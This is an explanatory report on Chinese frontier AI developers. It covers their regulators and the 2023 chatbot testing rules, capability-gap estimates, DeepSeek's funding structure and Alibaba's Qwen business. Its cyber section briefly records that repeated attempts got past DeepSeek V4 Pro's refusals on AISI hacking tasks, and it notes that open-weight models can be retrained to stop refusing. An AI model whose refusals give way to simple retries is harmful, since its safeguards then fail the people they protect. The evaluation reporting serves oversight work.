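# Chinese frontier AI developers and their institutional environment

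## The companies and the authorities they answer to

More than a dozen organisations in China train and publish capable general-purpose AI models. A handful are frontier developers, meaning that their models are at or near the best available anywhere. Most are private businesses. Some are start-ups founded in 2019 or later that do little besides develop AI models, while others ran search engines, online shops, games or telecoms equipment businesses first. All of them answer to the party-state, which consists of the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. Its agencies decide whether a company may open a chatbot to the Chinese public, sell itself to a foreign buyer, list its shares or send technology abroad.

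The eleven most important developers differ in age, ownership and whether they publish their models' weights (trained parameters). Anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are published.

| Developer | Founding year | Type of owner | Flagship, or model family | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Private company with hedge-fund origins | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | Yes |
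| Alibaba (Qwen team) | 1999 | Public company, New York and Hong Kong | Qwen 3.8 (preview, July 2026) | Many Qwen models, but not all the top versions |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | University spin-off; public company in Hong Kong since January 2026 | GLM-5.3 (2026) | Yes |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Private start-up with venture investors | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Yes, with commercial conditions |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Venture-backed start-up; public company in Hong Kong since January 2026 | MiniMax M series | Most versions |
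| StepFun | 2023 | Start-up with venture and local state investors | Step series | Some |
| ByteDance | 2012 | Private company | Doubao / Seed | Smaller models only |
| Tencent | 1998 | Public company, Hong Kong | Hunyuan | Some |
| Baidu | 2000 | Public company, New York and Hong Kong | Ernie | Some, since June 2025 |
| Huawei | 1987 | Private company that belongs to its employees | Pangu | Some |
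| Xiaomi | 2010 | Public company, Hong Kong | MiMo | Most versions |

Ownership can change within months. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of dispatches from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, that DeepSeek was partly state-owned by July 2026. They also heard that central and local governments both want equity in start-ups, and that companies planning to operate abroad often resist because a state shareholder can be a liability there. Officials can also influence companies through means such as golden shares, party committees and guidance funds. The field is also getting smaller. The conference's exhibition floor had more than 100 models in 2025, and Graylin and colleagues found far fewer a year later.

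A company's size affects what it publishes. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, observe that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are short of computing power and focus on a single flagship model, whereas Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a family of models in many sizes. Companies can also change their policies on openness quickly. Baidu's chief executive had been among the most vocal Chinese advocates of closed models until the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Alibaba has since become more guarded with some of its best models, which lab leaders in Shanghai attribute to business reasons. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), Alibaba released a preview of its latest model, Qwen 3.8, on July 19, 2026.

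### The distance from the best US models

The gap between a model and the leading models is usually stated as the number of months since the leading models reached the same score. That number depends a good deal on what the score measures.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Comparing open with closed models was nearly the same as comparing Chinese with US models at the time. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview at 150.2, while the best version of GPT-5.5, from the US company OpenAI, scored 159.4. These scores are imprecise, and the uncertainty range for Kimi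 K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159.

A direct comparison by country gives a longer lag. Epoch AI found that US developers had built every model at the frontier of the index since 2023, and that Chinese models, open and closed, were seven months behind on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025.

Two assessments suggest that four months is a low estimate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on, and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because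 testers often reach Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in cyber skills in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking apart compiled code, at difficulties from novice to expert. On these, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which the US company Anthropic had released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated company network that a model has to break into and cross in 32 steps without help, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months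 older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse.

AISI considers the network result the weaker evidence, since it rests on few scenarios and a model may stall because it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. The comparison includes US models only up to February 2026, so it omits Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months in its newest figure, from October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Its tests differ from AISI's, so the difference between the two figures does not show that the gap is widening.

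Most estimates published during 2026 put the US lead at four to eight months, both on general capability and on cyber. Headlines can suggest a smaller gap. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had nearly erased the US lead, based on its first place in tests of front-end coding, the building of web pages and interfaces. A preliminary joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found the same model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. Both findings can be true because they concern different skills.

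### Who regulates what

No single Chinese agency is in charge of AI. A company deals with a different one depending on what it wants to do.

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must go through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, algorithms and data. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out, and this link explains much about the rules. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, supplies the technical detail. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the CAC has held back from issuing new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence through TC260's documents.

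Other bodies oversee funding and ownership. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, steers investment and data-centre building and reviews foreign investment on security grounds. The China Securities Regulatory Commission oversees listings on mainland exchanges, and since March 2023 Chinese companies that list abroad, including in Hong Kong, have also had to file with it. Start-ups with a foreign holding company are not exempt, because the requirement depends on where the business operates.

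The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls, the subject of the draft rules of October 2026. Asia Society notes that higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can step in on sensitive cases, so MOFCOM may run the process without making the final decision. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security and investigates cybercrime.

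China lacks an agency that can both test a frontier model for severe dangers and act on the result. Asia Society calls this an expertise-authority gap and finds it in Washington as well. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute, probably has the best testing skills in China, but Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would have a conflict of interest in judging those of competitors.

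### One chatbot through the 2023 rules

A Chinese start-up that has trained its own model and wants to release a chatbot in the country's app stores must follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15.

The start-up first works out whether it has to register. Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, Article 17 applies to a chatbot open to everyone. If the start-up had only connected its app to another company's registered model, a lighter registration with the provincial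 office of the CAC would be enough.

The next step is testing, for which TC260 set the criteria in February 2024 in its Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values" (such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity), discrimination, commercial violations such as breach of copyright, infringement of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccuracy in services where accuracy matters.

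The company checks its training data before it checks the model. It samples each source and drops any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and 96% of them must be acceptable.

To test the model itself, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, measure refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The harmless bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question.

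The company sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC. The file contains an application form, the assessment report, the user agreement, the instructions for the people who label training data, a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and the test questions. Officials try out the chatbot themselves, and the file goes on to the CAC in Beijing. If the application succeeds, the service appears on a public list and the company displays its registration number in the app. This step is more than a formality, although the Chinese term for it means "filing". Asia Society describes it as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services.

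The duties continue after launch. When the chatbot produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. The provider must also label AI-generated material and run a complaints channel. If inspectors ask, it must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A bank therefore does not have to register an in-house assistant, and a laboratory does not have to register an unreleased model, however capable. The Measures also do not cover services offered only to users abroad, and they do not mention publishing model weights.

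None of the 31 risks covered by the tests concerns a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or to act outside human control. A developer can therefore do everything the CAC requires without ever measuring these abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro only occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

### Open weights and open source

Chinese companies and officials usually call their downloadable models "open source", although most are only open-weight. Anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. But the parameters are only the result of training, so outsiders cannot use them to check what went into the model or to rebuild it.

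Many researchers therefore hold that true open source also requires releasing the training data and code, which Meinhardt and colleagues describe as uncommon. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and terms that allow use for any purpose.

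Many open-weight models don't meet those terms either. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. By 2025 licences were becoming freer, and DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 both allowed broad use, modification and redistribution. Kimi K3's licence brought back restrictions. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, larger businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry its branding. These conditions don't apply to internal use.

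Whether a model's weights are public matters more for risk than its licence does. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model, block a customer or withdraw the model. AISI notes that publishing the weights permanently removes these options, and that users can then often train the model to stop refusing requests. Public weights also benefit users, who can keep their data on their own machines and depend on a model that no developer can change or cancel.

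### The two senses of anquan

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so a translator's choice between them can change what a rule appears to be about. Article 17 of the 2023 Measures, for example, requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society to carry out an *anquan* assessment under the relevant state rules. A foreign reader who sees "safety assessment" will picture tests of whether the model could hurt people or get out of control, while "security assessment" implies a concern with threats to the state, its networks and public order. The 31 risks suggest that "security" is closer, although the items on discrimination and privacy fit "safety".

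People near the regulators use the word in much the same way. Contacts of Graylin and colleagues described its working definition as security and information control, with comparatively little attention to chemical or biological misuse. In the same set of dispatches, Triolo reports that the meaning is starting to widen, citing Xi Jinping's remarks on AI risk at the Shanghai conference and the growing number of institutes that study loss of control.

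TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which has *anquan* in its Chinese title, is the clearest official sign of the word's wider meaning. The second version, of September 2025, covers loss of human control and AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in it for developers, operators and users. But the framework is a non-binding technical document, and a company can register a chatbot without following it.

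## DeepSeek and the hedge fund that paid for it

DeepSeek began as a research unit inside High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that picks its trades with statistical models instead of human stock-pickers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, started High-Flyer with two university classmates he had begun trading with during the global financial crisis. He set up DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund's AI unit, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

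A fund of this kind needs programmers, mathematicians and fast computers for its ordinary business, and High-Flyer had two computing clusters before DeepSeek existed. By the firm's account, Fire-Flyer 1 had about 1,100 graphics processors (the chips that train AI models) and cost around 200 million yuan. Fire-Flyer 2, begun in 2021, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and a budget of 1 billion yuan. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes the second cluster's design. The engineers used the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server, and reported coming close to the performance of Nvidia's complete machines at half the cost and with 40% less energy. The United States restricted exports of the A100 to China in October 2022, so DeepSeek started with hardware that a new Chinese competitor could no longer readily buy.

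### Research on trading profits

A hedge fund manager charges its clients a yearly fee, keeps a share of what it earns for them, and can also trade with its own money. Whatever remains after salaries and other costs belongs to the firm's owners to spend as they like, and at High-Flyer part of it went to DeepSeek. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only source of funding until that round. The total High-Flyer spent is not public, because DeepSeek is a private company with no routine duty to disclose its finances.

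This spared DeepSeek two pressures that most AI start-ups face. Venture capital funds have to return money to their own backers after some years, so they need the companies they own to list or be sold. Investors also like to see revenue before they fund another round, which pushes start-ups to release products on a schedule. Liang refused outside money from the beginning, and also said he was in no hurry to list the company (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). DeepSeek could therefore do research without planning a product and give its models away, and its economical training methods helped keep costs low enough for one sponsor to pay.

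The drawback was that DeepSeek depended entirely on one man and one business. If High-Flyer had a few bad years on the Chinese stock market, DeepSeek had no other investor to turn to.

The lack of investors also made it harder to keep staff. Start-ups usually pay researchers partly in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The value of an option depends on what the shares are worth, and DeepSeek's shares had no market price because no outsider had ever bought one. Competitors could offer high salaries and shares that did have a market price. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share and at one point traded at HK$2,980. 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) names three researchers who left: Luo Fuli, a main contributor to DeepSeek-V3, who went to Xiaomi; Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, who went to ByteDance; and Wang Bingxuan, who went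 to Tencent.

### Liang's stake before the first round

DeepSeek's ownership is easiest to follow through its registered capital, the amount shareholders have formally committed to the company in the Chinese business registry. A shareholder's percentage of this capital is their stake in the company, though the amount is tiny compared with what investors pay for their shares.

In April 2026 DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liang subscribed for all the new capital, which raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%. A partnership in Ningbo held the other 66%. Including his share of the partnership, Liang had an economic interest of 84.29% but 100% of the votes, as 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％* reports. Other people were entitled to almost 16% of DeepSeek's value but had no votes. Two months later, Liang offered outside investors similar terms.

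### The June 2026 round

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in mid-June, raising about 51 billion yuan. Liang invested the most, about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Tencent invested about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith invested about 3 billion each, and two smaller investment firms about 1.5 billion each. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central state fund of about 60 billion yuan, invested just under 1 billion.

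The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* gives the main terms, which the news site The Information first reported. Outside investors could not buy shares in DeepSeek itself. They had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights, and keep their stakes for five years. The only exception was the National AI fund, which invested directly, has voting rights, and can sell at any time.

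A limited partnership suits this purpose well because the limited partners supply the money and share in the gains, while a general partner makes the decisions. Liang owns 99% of the general partner, a small company called Hangzhou Chengce. Tencent therefore owns part of a partnership that owns shares in DeepSeek, and Liang's company decides how to vote those shares.

The investors got some rights in return. HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權* mentions priority access to financial information and the right to invest first in later rounds. DeepSeek also checked who was behind each investing fund, to avoid having unknown shareholders. People close to Liang said the lock-up was meant to select patient investors who would support his commitment to open-source AI. A stock market listing would end the lock-up early.

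These terms come from unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm them at the time. The business registry later supported their general outline. In July it listed two new shareholders, the partnership with about 8.52% and the National AI fund with about 0.28%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The registry entries don't show how voting rights are divided, so that information still comes from press reports.

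The price is better documented, because the luggage maker Anhui Korrun had invested in one of the participating funds and had to disclose this to the stock exchange. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reports that the fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which values the company at about 351 billion yuan. The National AI fund's investment and stake imply almost the same valuation, so it seems to have paid the ordinary price and still received voting rights that Tencent, which invested ten times as much, did not get.

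It is unclear what Liang's 20 billion bought. This round raised registered capital from 15 million to 16.45 million yuan, and the two new shareholders account for the whole increase, which leaves no new shares for Liang. His stake did rise during the spring. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts it at nearly 90% just before the round, compared with 84.29% in April. The 20 billion may have paid for that increase, but no public document confirms it.

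### The second round and the dilution

Weeks later, in July, DeepSeek began to seek another 50 billion yuan. It then doubled the target and raised about 105.5 billion by the end of October. The money went into a new partnership with 31 outside partners, again with Hangzhou Chengce as general partner. These investors have no votes either, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

Tencent and CATL again led the outside investors, with about 10 billion yuan each. China Mobile and CITIC Securities each hold 7.65% of the partnership, which works out at about 8 billion yuan. Monolith raised its contribution from 3 billion to 7.5 billion. The other partners include the phone maker vivo, the carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea, the delivery company Meituan and the social media platform Xiaohongshu. JD.com, which had paid about 3 billion in June, is not listed as a partner.

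DeepSeek had little trouble setting the terms of its financing. In *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, a report for the financial newspaper Star Market Daily, 杨 (2026) writes that some investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned that there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also vetted its investors, and turned down one that several funds had wanted to bring in.

Sources differ on why DeepSeek, which had refused outside money for years, needed so much of it. *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), from the newsletter CIW News, argues that the June round was about keeping staff and had little to do with a shortage of computing power. Reuters gave both reasons. The second round is hard to explain by staff costs alone. While it was under way, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips in China rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, according to 智东西's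 *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. At the higher price, the entire second round would buy about 5,500 servers, or 44,000 chips. The same report adds that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly to have cash in hand if the AI boom ended.

The new shares reduced everyone else's percentage, an effect that investors call dilution. Registered capital rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, or by 21.1%. Liang took no new shares, so the number he owned stayed the same while the total grew. His 81.65% became

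81.65% / 1.211 = 67.4%

which matches the figure that The Straits Times took from registry filings. Dilution did not make him poorer. At the June price his 81.65% was worth about 286 billion yuan on paper. Investors in the second round valued the company at about 500 billion yuan before their own money, and so at about 605 billion with it, which makes his 67.4% worth about 408 billion.

Published valuations of DeepSeek after the round vary. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives 615.5 billion yuan, and 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives 607.8 billion. The registry data best fit a valuation of about 605 billion. Tencent's reported 10 billion yuan is 9.5653% of the partnership, which implies that the partnership collected about 104.5 billion for its 17.265% stake in DeepSeek.

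The second round created new shares equal to 17.43% of the enlarged company, and the partnership took all of them except a stake of about 0.16% of the company. At the round's price, that stake is worth just under 1 billion yuan, about what the National AI fund reportedly invested when it bought in again in the autumn. If the fund bought those shares, it now owns about 0.4% of DeepSeek.

| Holder | Stake after the June round | Stake after the second round | Who votes |
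|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 81.65% | 67.4% | Liang |
| Partnership of June investors | 8.52% | about 7.0% | Liang's company |
| Partnership of autumn investors | none | 17.3% | Liang's company |
| National AI fund | 0.28% | about 0.4% (inferred) | The fund |
| Others | about 9.5% | about 7.9% | Liang, if the April arrangement still holds |

As the table shows, Liang is entitled to about two-thirds of DeepSeek's value but controls at least 91% of the votes. He controls more than 99% if he still votes the remaining holders' shares, as he did in April. CIW News puts his control after the June round at roughly 84%, but that was his economic interest in April, before any outsider had invested.

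### How much the state owns

When Graylin and colleagues described DeepSeek as partly state-owned in July 2026, the only state stake on record was the National AI fund's 0.28%.

State money became much more important in the second round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* is the origin of a widely repeated figure, that state-owned investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in June. The report relies on details of the round that the site obtained privately, but the business registry offers a way to check it. 杨 lists every partner's share of the new partnership:

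- China Mobile: 7.65%
- CITIC Securities: 7.65%
- a fund linked to the insurer China Life: 4.78%
- China Telecom: 2.87%
- two investment vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC: 1.91% together
- a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC: 1.60%

These add up to 26.5% of the partnership. Including the National AI fund's separate investment of about 1 billion yuan, the state-linked share of the whole round is reportedly 27%.

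The exact number depends on which investors count as the state. SMIC also has private shareholders, for instance, so one could exclude its fund. But several private funds on the list have their own backers, and some of that money may come from the state.

An investor's share of the round is also much larger than its share of the company. The state-linked partners hold 26.5% of a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, or 4.6% of the company, and the National AI fund brings the state-linked total to about 5%. State-linked investors paid more than 28 billion yuan in the second round, compared with about 1 billion in June. Nearly all of their second-round money bought non-voting shares, which puts China Mobile in the same position as Tencent.

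At least one state investor stayed out of the second round because its own requirements ruled out investing through such a structure, according to 杨.

### Plans for a Shanghai listing

DeepSeek is preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, and has hired CITIC Securities to manage the process. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026) reported that in September the bank was examining DeepSeek's books and business, but the two had not yet signed a formal agreement for the "tutoring" period that precedes a mainland listing. CITIC Securities has since acquired about 1.3% of DeepSeek through the second partnership.

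In late September the company appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. 刘 cites market reports of a plan to submit the prospectus by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* reports that a corporate restructuring is supposed to come first. IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) cites registry records showing that on November 24 DeepSeek filed new articles of association and added telecoms services and the import and export of technology to its registered business. These changes may be part of the preparation for the listing, though the company has not explained them.

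The timetable looks uncertain as of early December 2026. The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes a global fall in technology shares. Zhipu's shares had fallen more than 85% from their June peak, and MiniMax's had dropped below their issue price. The article also cites a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed people, that the China Securities Regulatory Commission had informally told investment banks to pause new listings. The commission has published no such rule.

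Besides changing DeepSeek's access to money, a listing would release the June investors from their lock-up and require the company to publish accounts, probably including its dealings with High-Flyer. It is not yet known whether the investors in the partnerships would get voting rights.

### A founder's company or a national champion

Observers disagree about what DeepSeek has become. Some think it is still Liang's research company and that he has merely got others to pay for it. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang told prospective investors in May that DeepSeek was interested only in making AI models more intelligent. His goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities. The terms he got afterwards suit a founder who doesn't want investors to interfere with that goal.

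His plans may be somewhat broader than he told them. By October DeepSeek had agreed to lead a funding round for Winverse AI, a robotics start-up, and had bought 2% of the robot maker Unitree. Some of the internet companies that invested in the second round also expect to do business with DeepSeek. This does not weaken his control, but it suggests that the company is moving away from pure research.

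The other view is that DeepSeek is becoming a national champion, a company that the state supports and expects to serve national goals. CIW News makes the strongest version of this case, arguing that because Beijing received the only outside vote, a business dealing with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with both Liang and Beijing. The second round added two state telecoms operators and a fund linked to the country's leading chipmaker. According to 杨, many investors also said that supporting Chinese AI models was one of their reasons for investing.

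DeepSeek's technical work also fits the role. On December 1, 2026, it published a version of DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users, for Huawei's Ascend chips. The state newspaper Global Times celebrated the release in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*, quoting an analyst who took it as proof that Chinese hardware can run large models to a high standard. But DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's chips, and rising Nvidia prices give DeepSeek a commercial reason to make its software work on Huawei's.

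The reported terms support the first view. A holder with 0.4% of the votes cannot pass or block a resolution, and Liang can outvote all other shareholders combined. The state-linked companies that joined in the autumn accepted the same conditions as private ones. CIW News also mentions an outside "seat", but the only terms it lists for the National AI fund are votes and exemption from the lock-up. DeepSeek's articles of association are not public and could give the fund a veto or another special right, but no report has mentioned one.

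It is unclear from the reports why Liang made an exception for the National AI fund, a central government fund that supplied only 2% of the June money. He may have wanted a state shareholder for protection, or the fund may have refused to invest on any other terms. No other investor got the same treatment, including the company that invested ten times as much.

The shareholdings are also a poor guide to what the authorities can make DeepSeek do. The company needs the CAC's approval for its chatbot and the securities regulator's approval for its listing, and would need both even if the state owned no shares.

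## Alibaba's Qwen team inside a cloud company

Qwen's researchers never had to look for a sponsor because they work for Alibaba, a listed group that earns most of its money from online shopping and also rents out computing power through Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba can spend far more on chips than High-Flyer could, but the researchers have to share those chips with paying customers.

The team's longtime technical lead, Lin Junyang, joined Alibaba in 2019 and worked on models for language and images before Qwen. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), Alibaba opened a test version of Qwen in April 2023 and released it fully that September. The first Qwen language model had 7 billion parameters. Versions for images, audio, mathematics, programming and step-by-step reasoning followed.

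Alibaba gave most of these models away in sizes ranging from those that run on a laptop to those that need a rack of servers, so developers could choose one that fitted their machines. The usual licence, Apache 2.0, allows free commercial use. By September 2025 Alibaba had published more than 300 open models, including its Wan image and video models, according to a company announcement in Alam Rakamy's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Strategic Roadmaps for the Next Generation AI Innovations*. Qwen became the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world.

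### How free models are supposed to pay

Alibaba earns nothing when a start-up downloads a small Qwen model, trains it further on its own data and builds a product on it. But if the product succeeds, the start-up needs more computing power than it owns, and it may also want a stronger model for the hardest requests. Alibaba Cloud sells both. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Eddie Wu, who runs both the group and its cloud business, has described local and cloud-hosted models as complementary for this reason.

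Cloud revenue helps pay for Alibaba's data centres, which the company uses both to serve customers and to train the next Qwen model. In 2025 it committed 380 billion yuan over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure.

The weak point is that the start-up does not have to rent from Alibaba, since any other cloud company can download the same weights and sell access to them. Alibaba seems to have noticed this. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan in August to claim a share of what large commercial users earn from Alibaba's next open-weight model.

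### The September 2026 results

Alibaba's results for July to September 2026, published on November 19, allow a partial test of this logic.

| Item | Billion yuan | A year earlier, or growth |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the AI cloud unit | 60.97 | up 53% |
| AI-related products within it | 17.92 | more than doubled |
| Adjusted profit of the AI cloud unit | 8.84 | up 121% |
| Capital spending of the group | 50.48 | up 60% |
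| Free cash flow of the group | -34.47 | -21.84 |

The cloud business is growing faster than in the same quarter of 2025, when its revenue rose 34%, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. In the 2026 quarter, recurring revenue from outside customers, which excludes sales of computing equipment, rose 67%, and Alibaba Group (2026) attributes this largely to AI products. Those products brought in about twice the 8.97 billion yuan that TMTPost's *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”* reports for the March quarter. Alibaba reorganized its business units between the two quarters, so the figures may not cover exactly the same products.

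But the cloud unit does not yet pay for its own expansion. The group's capital spending was nearly six times the cloud unit's profit, according to *Çinli teknoloji devinden 40,7 milyar dolarlık bilanço!* (2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*, the e-commerce unit earned 38.85 billion yuan on the same adjusted measure, so e-commerce still covers much of the cost. Alibaba also sold about $10 billion of new shares in August to fund data centres. Its cash and liquid investments were 488 billion yuan at the end of September, enough for about 14 more quarters of the same outflow, before counting debts.

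The first link in the chain is the hardest to check because Alibaba's headline figures do not separate customers who came through a free Qwen model from those who would have come anyway. Some customers are AI developers renting chips to train their own models, a business that cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom* says has grown strongly. AI revenue has also more than doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row, while Alibaba published some of its best models and withheld others. The results show that selling AI computing works for Alibaba, but they provide much less evidence about whether it needs to give models away to do so.

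### Lin on the shortage of computing power

Chips can't be used for research while they are serving customers. Lin complained about this at a forum at Tsinghua University in Beijing in January 2026. He said OpenAI devoted a massive amount of computing power to next-generation research, whereas at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", as quoted by Business Standard.

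He also estimated that US computing infrastructure was probably ten to a hundred times larger than China's, and thought Chinese companies were unlikely to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic with a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years. He saw one benefit in scarcity, which pushed engineers to design algorithms and hardware together.

Commercial success is supposed to pay for the next Qwen model, but Lin's account suggests that in the short run it takes chips away from the people building that model.

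### The resignations of March 2026

Lin announced on X early on March 4, Beijing time, that he was stepping down, less than a day after his team had released new open models in the Qwen3.5 series. Several colleagues left too. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* names Hui Binyuan, who worked on the coding models, Yu Bowen, who led post-training, and Li Kaixin, who worked on Qwen3.5 and the vision models. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 5.3% in Hong Kong that day, partly because investors were selling AI stocks in general.

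The dispute was at least partly about how to organise the work. A language model first learns from large amounts of text, which is called pre-training, and is then taught to follow instructions and carry out tasks, which is called post-training. Lin's team did both and ran much of its own computing infrastructure. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, as summarised by TMTPost, Alibaba's Tongyi Laboratory, which included Qwen, planned to replace this arrangement with separate teams for pre-training, post-training, text and multimodal work. LeMagIT's *Alibaba change de stratégie IA et perd les têtes pensantes de Qwen* adds that these teams were to merge with the laboratory's image and voice groups.

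Both designs have advantages. In a small integrated team, a researcher who finds a fault late in training can change the data that caused it without asking another department. Dividing teams by function makes it easier to share specialists and chips between text, image and voice models. TMTPost argues that Lin's team had been fast but rather cut off from the rest of Alibaba, which mattered more once the company wanted to build all its businesses on Qwen.

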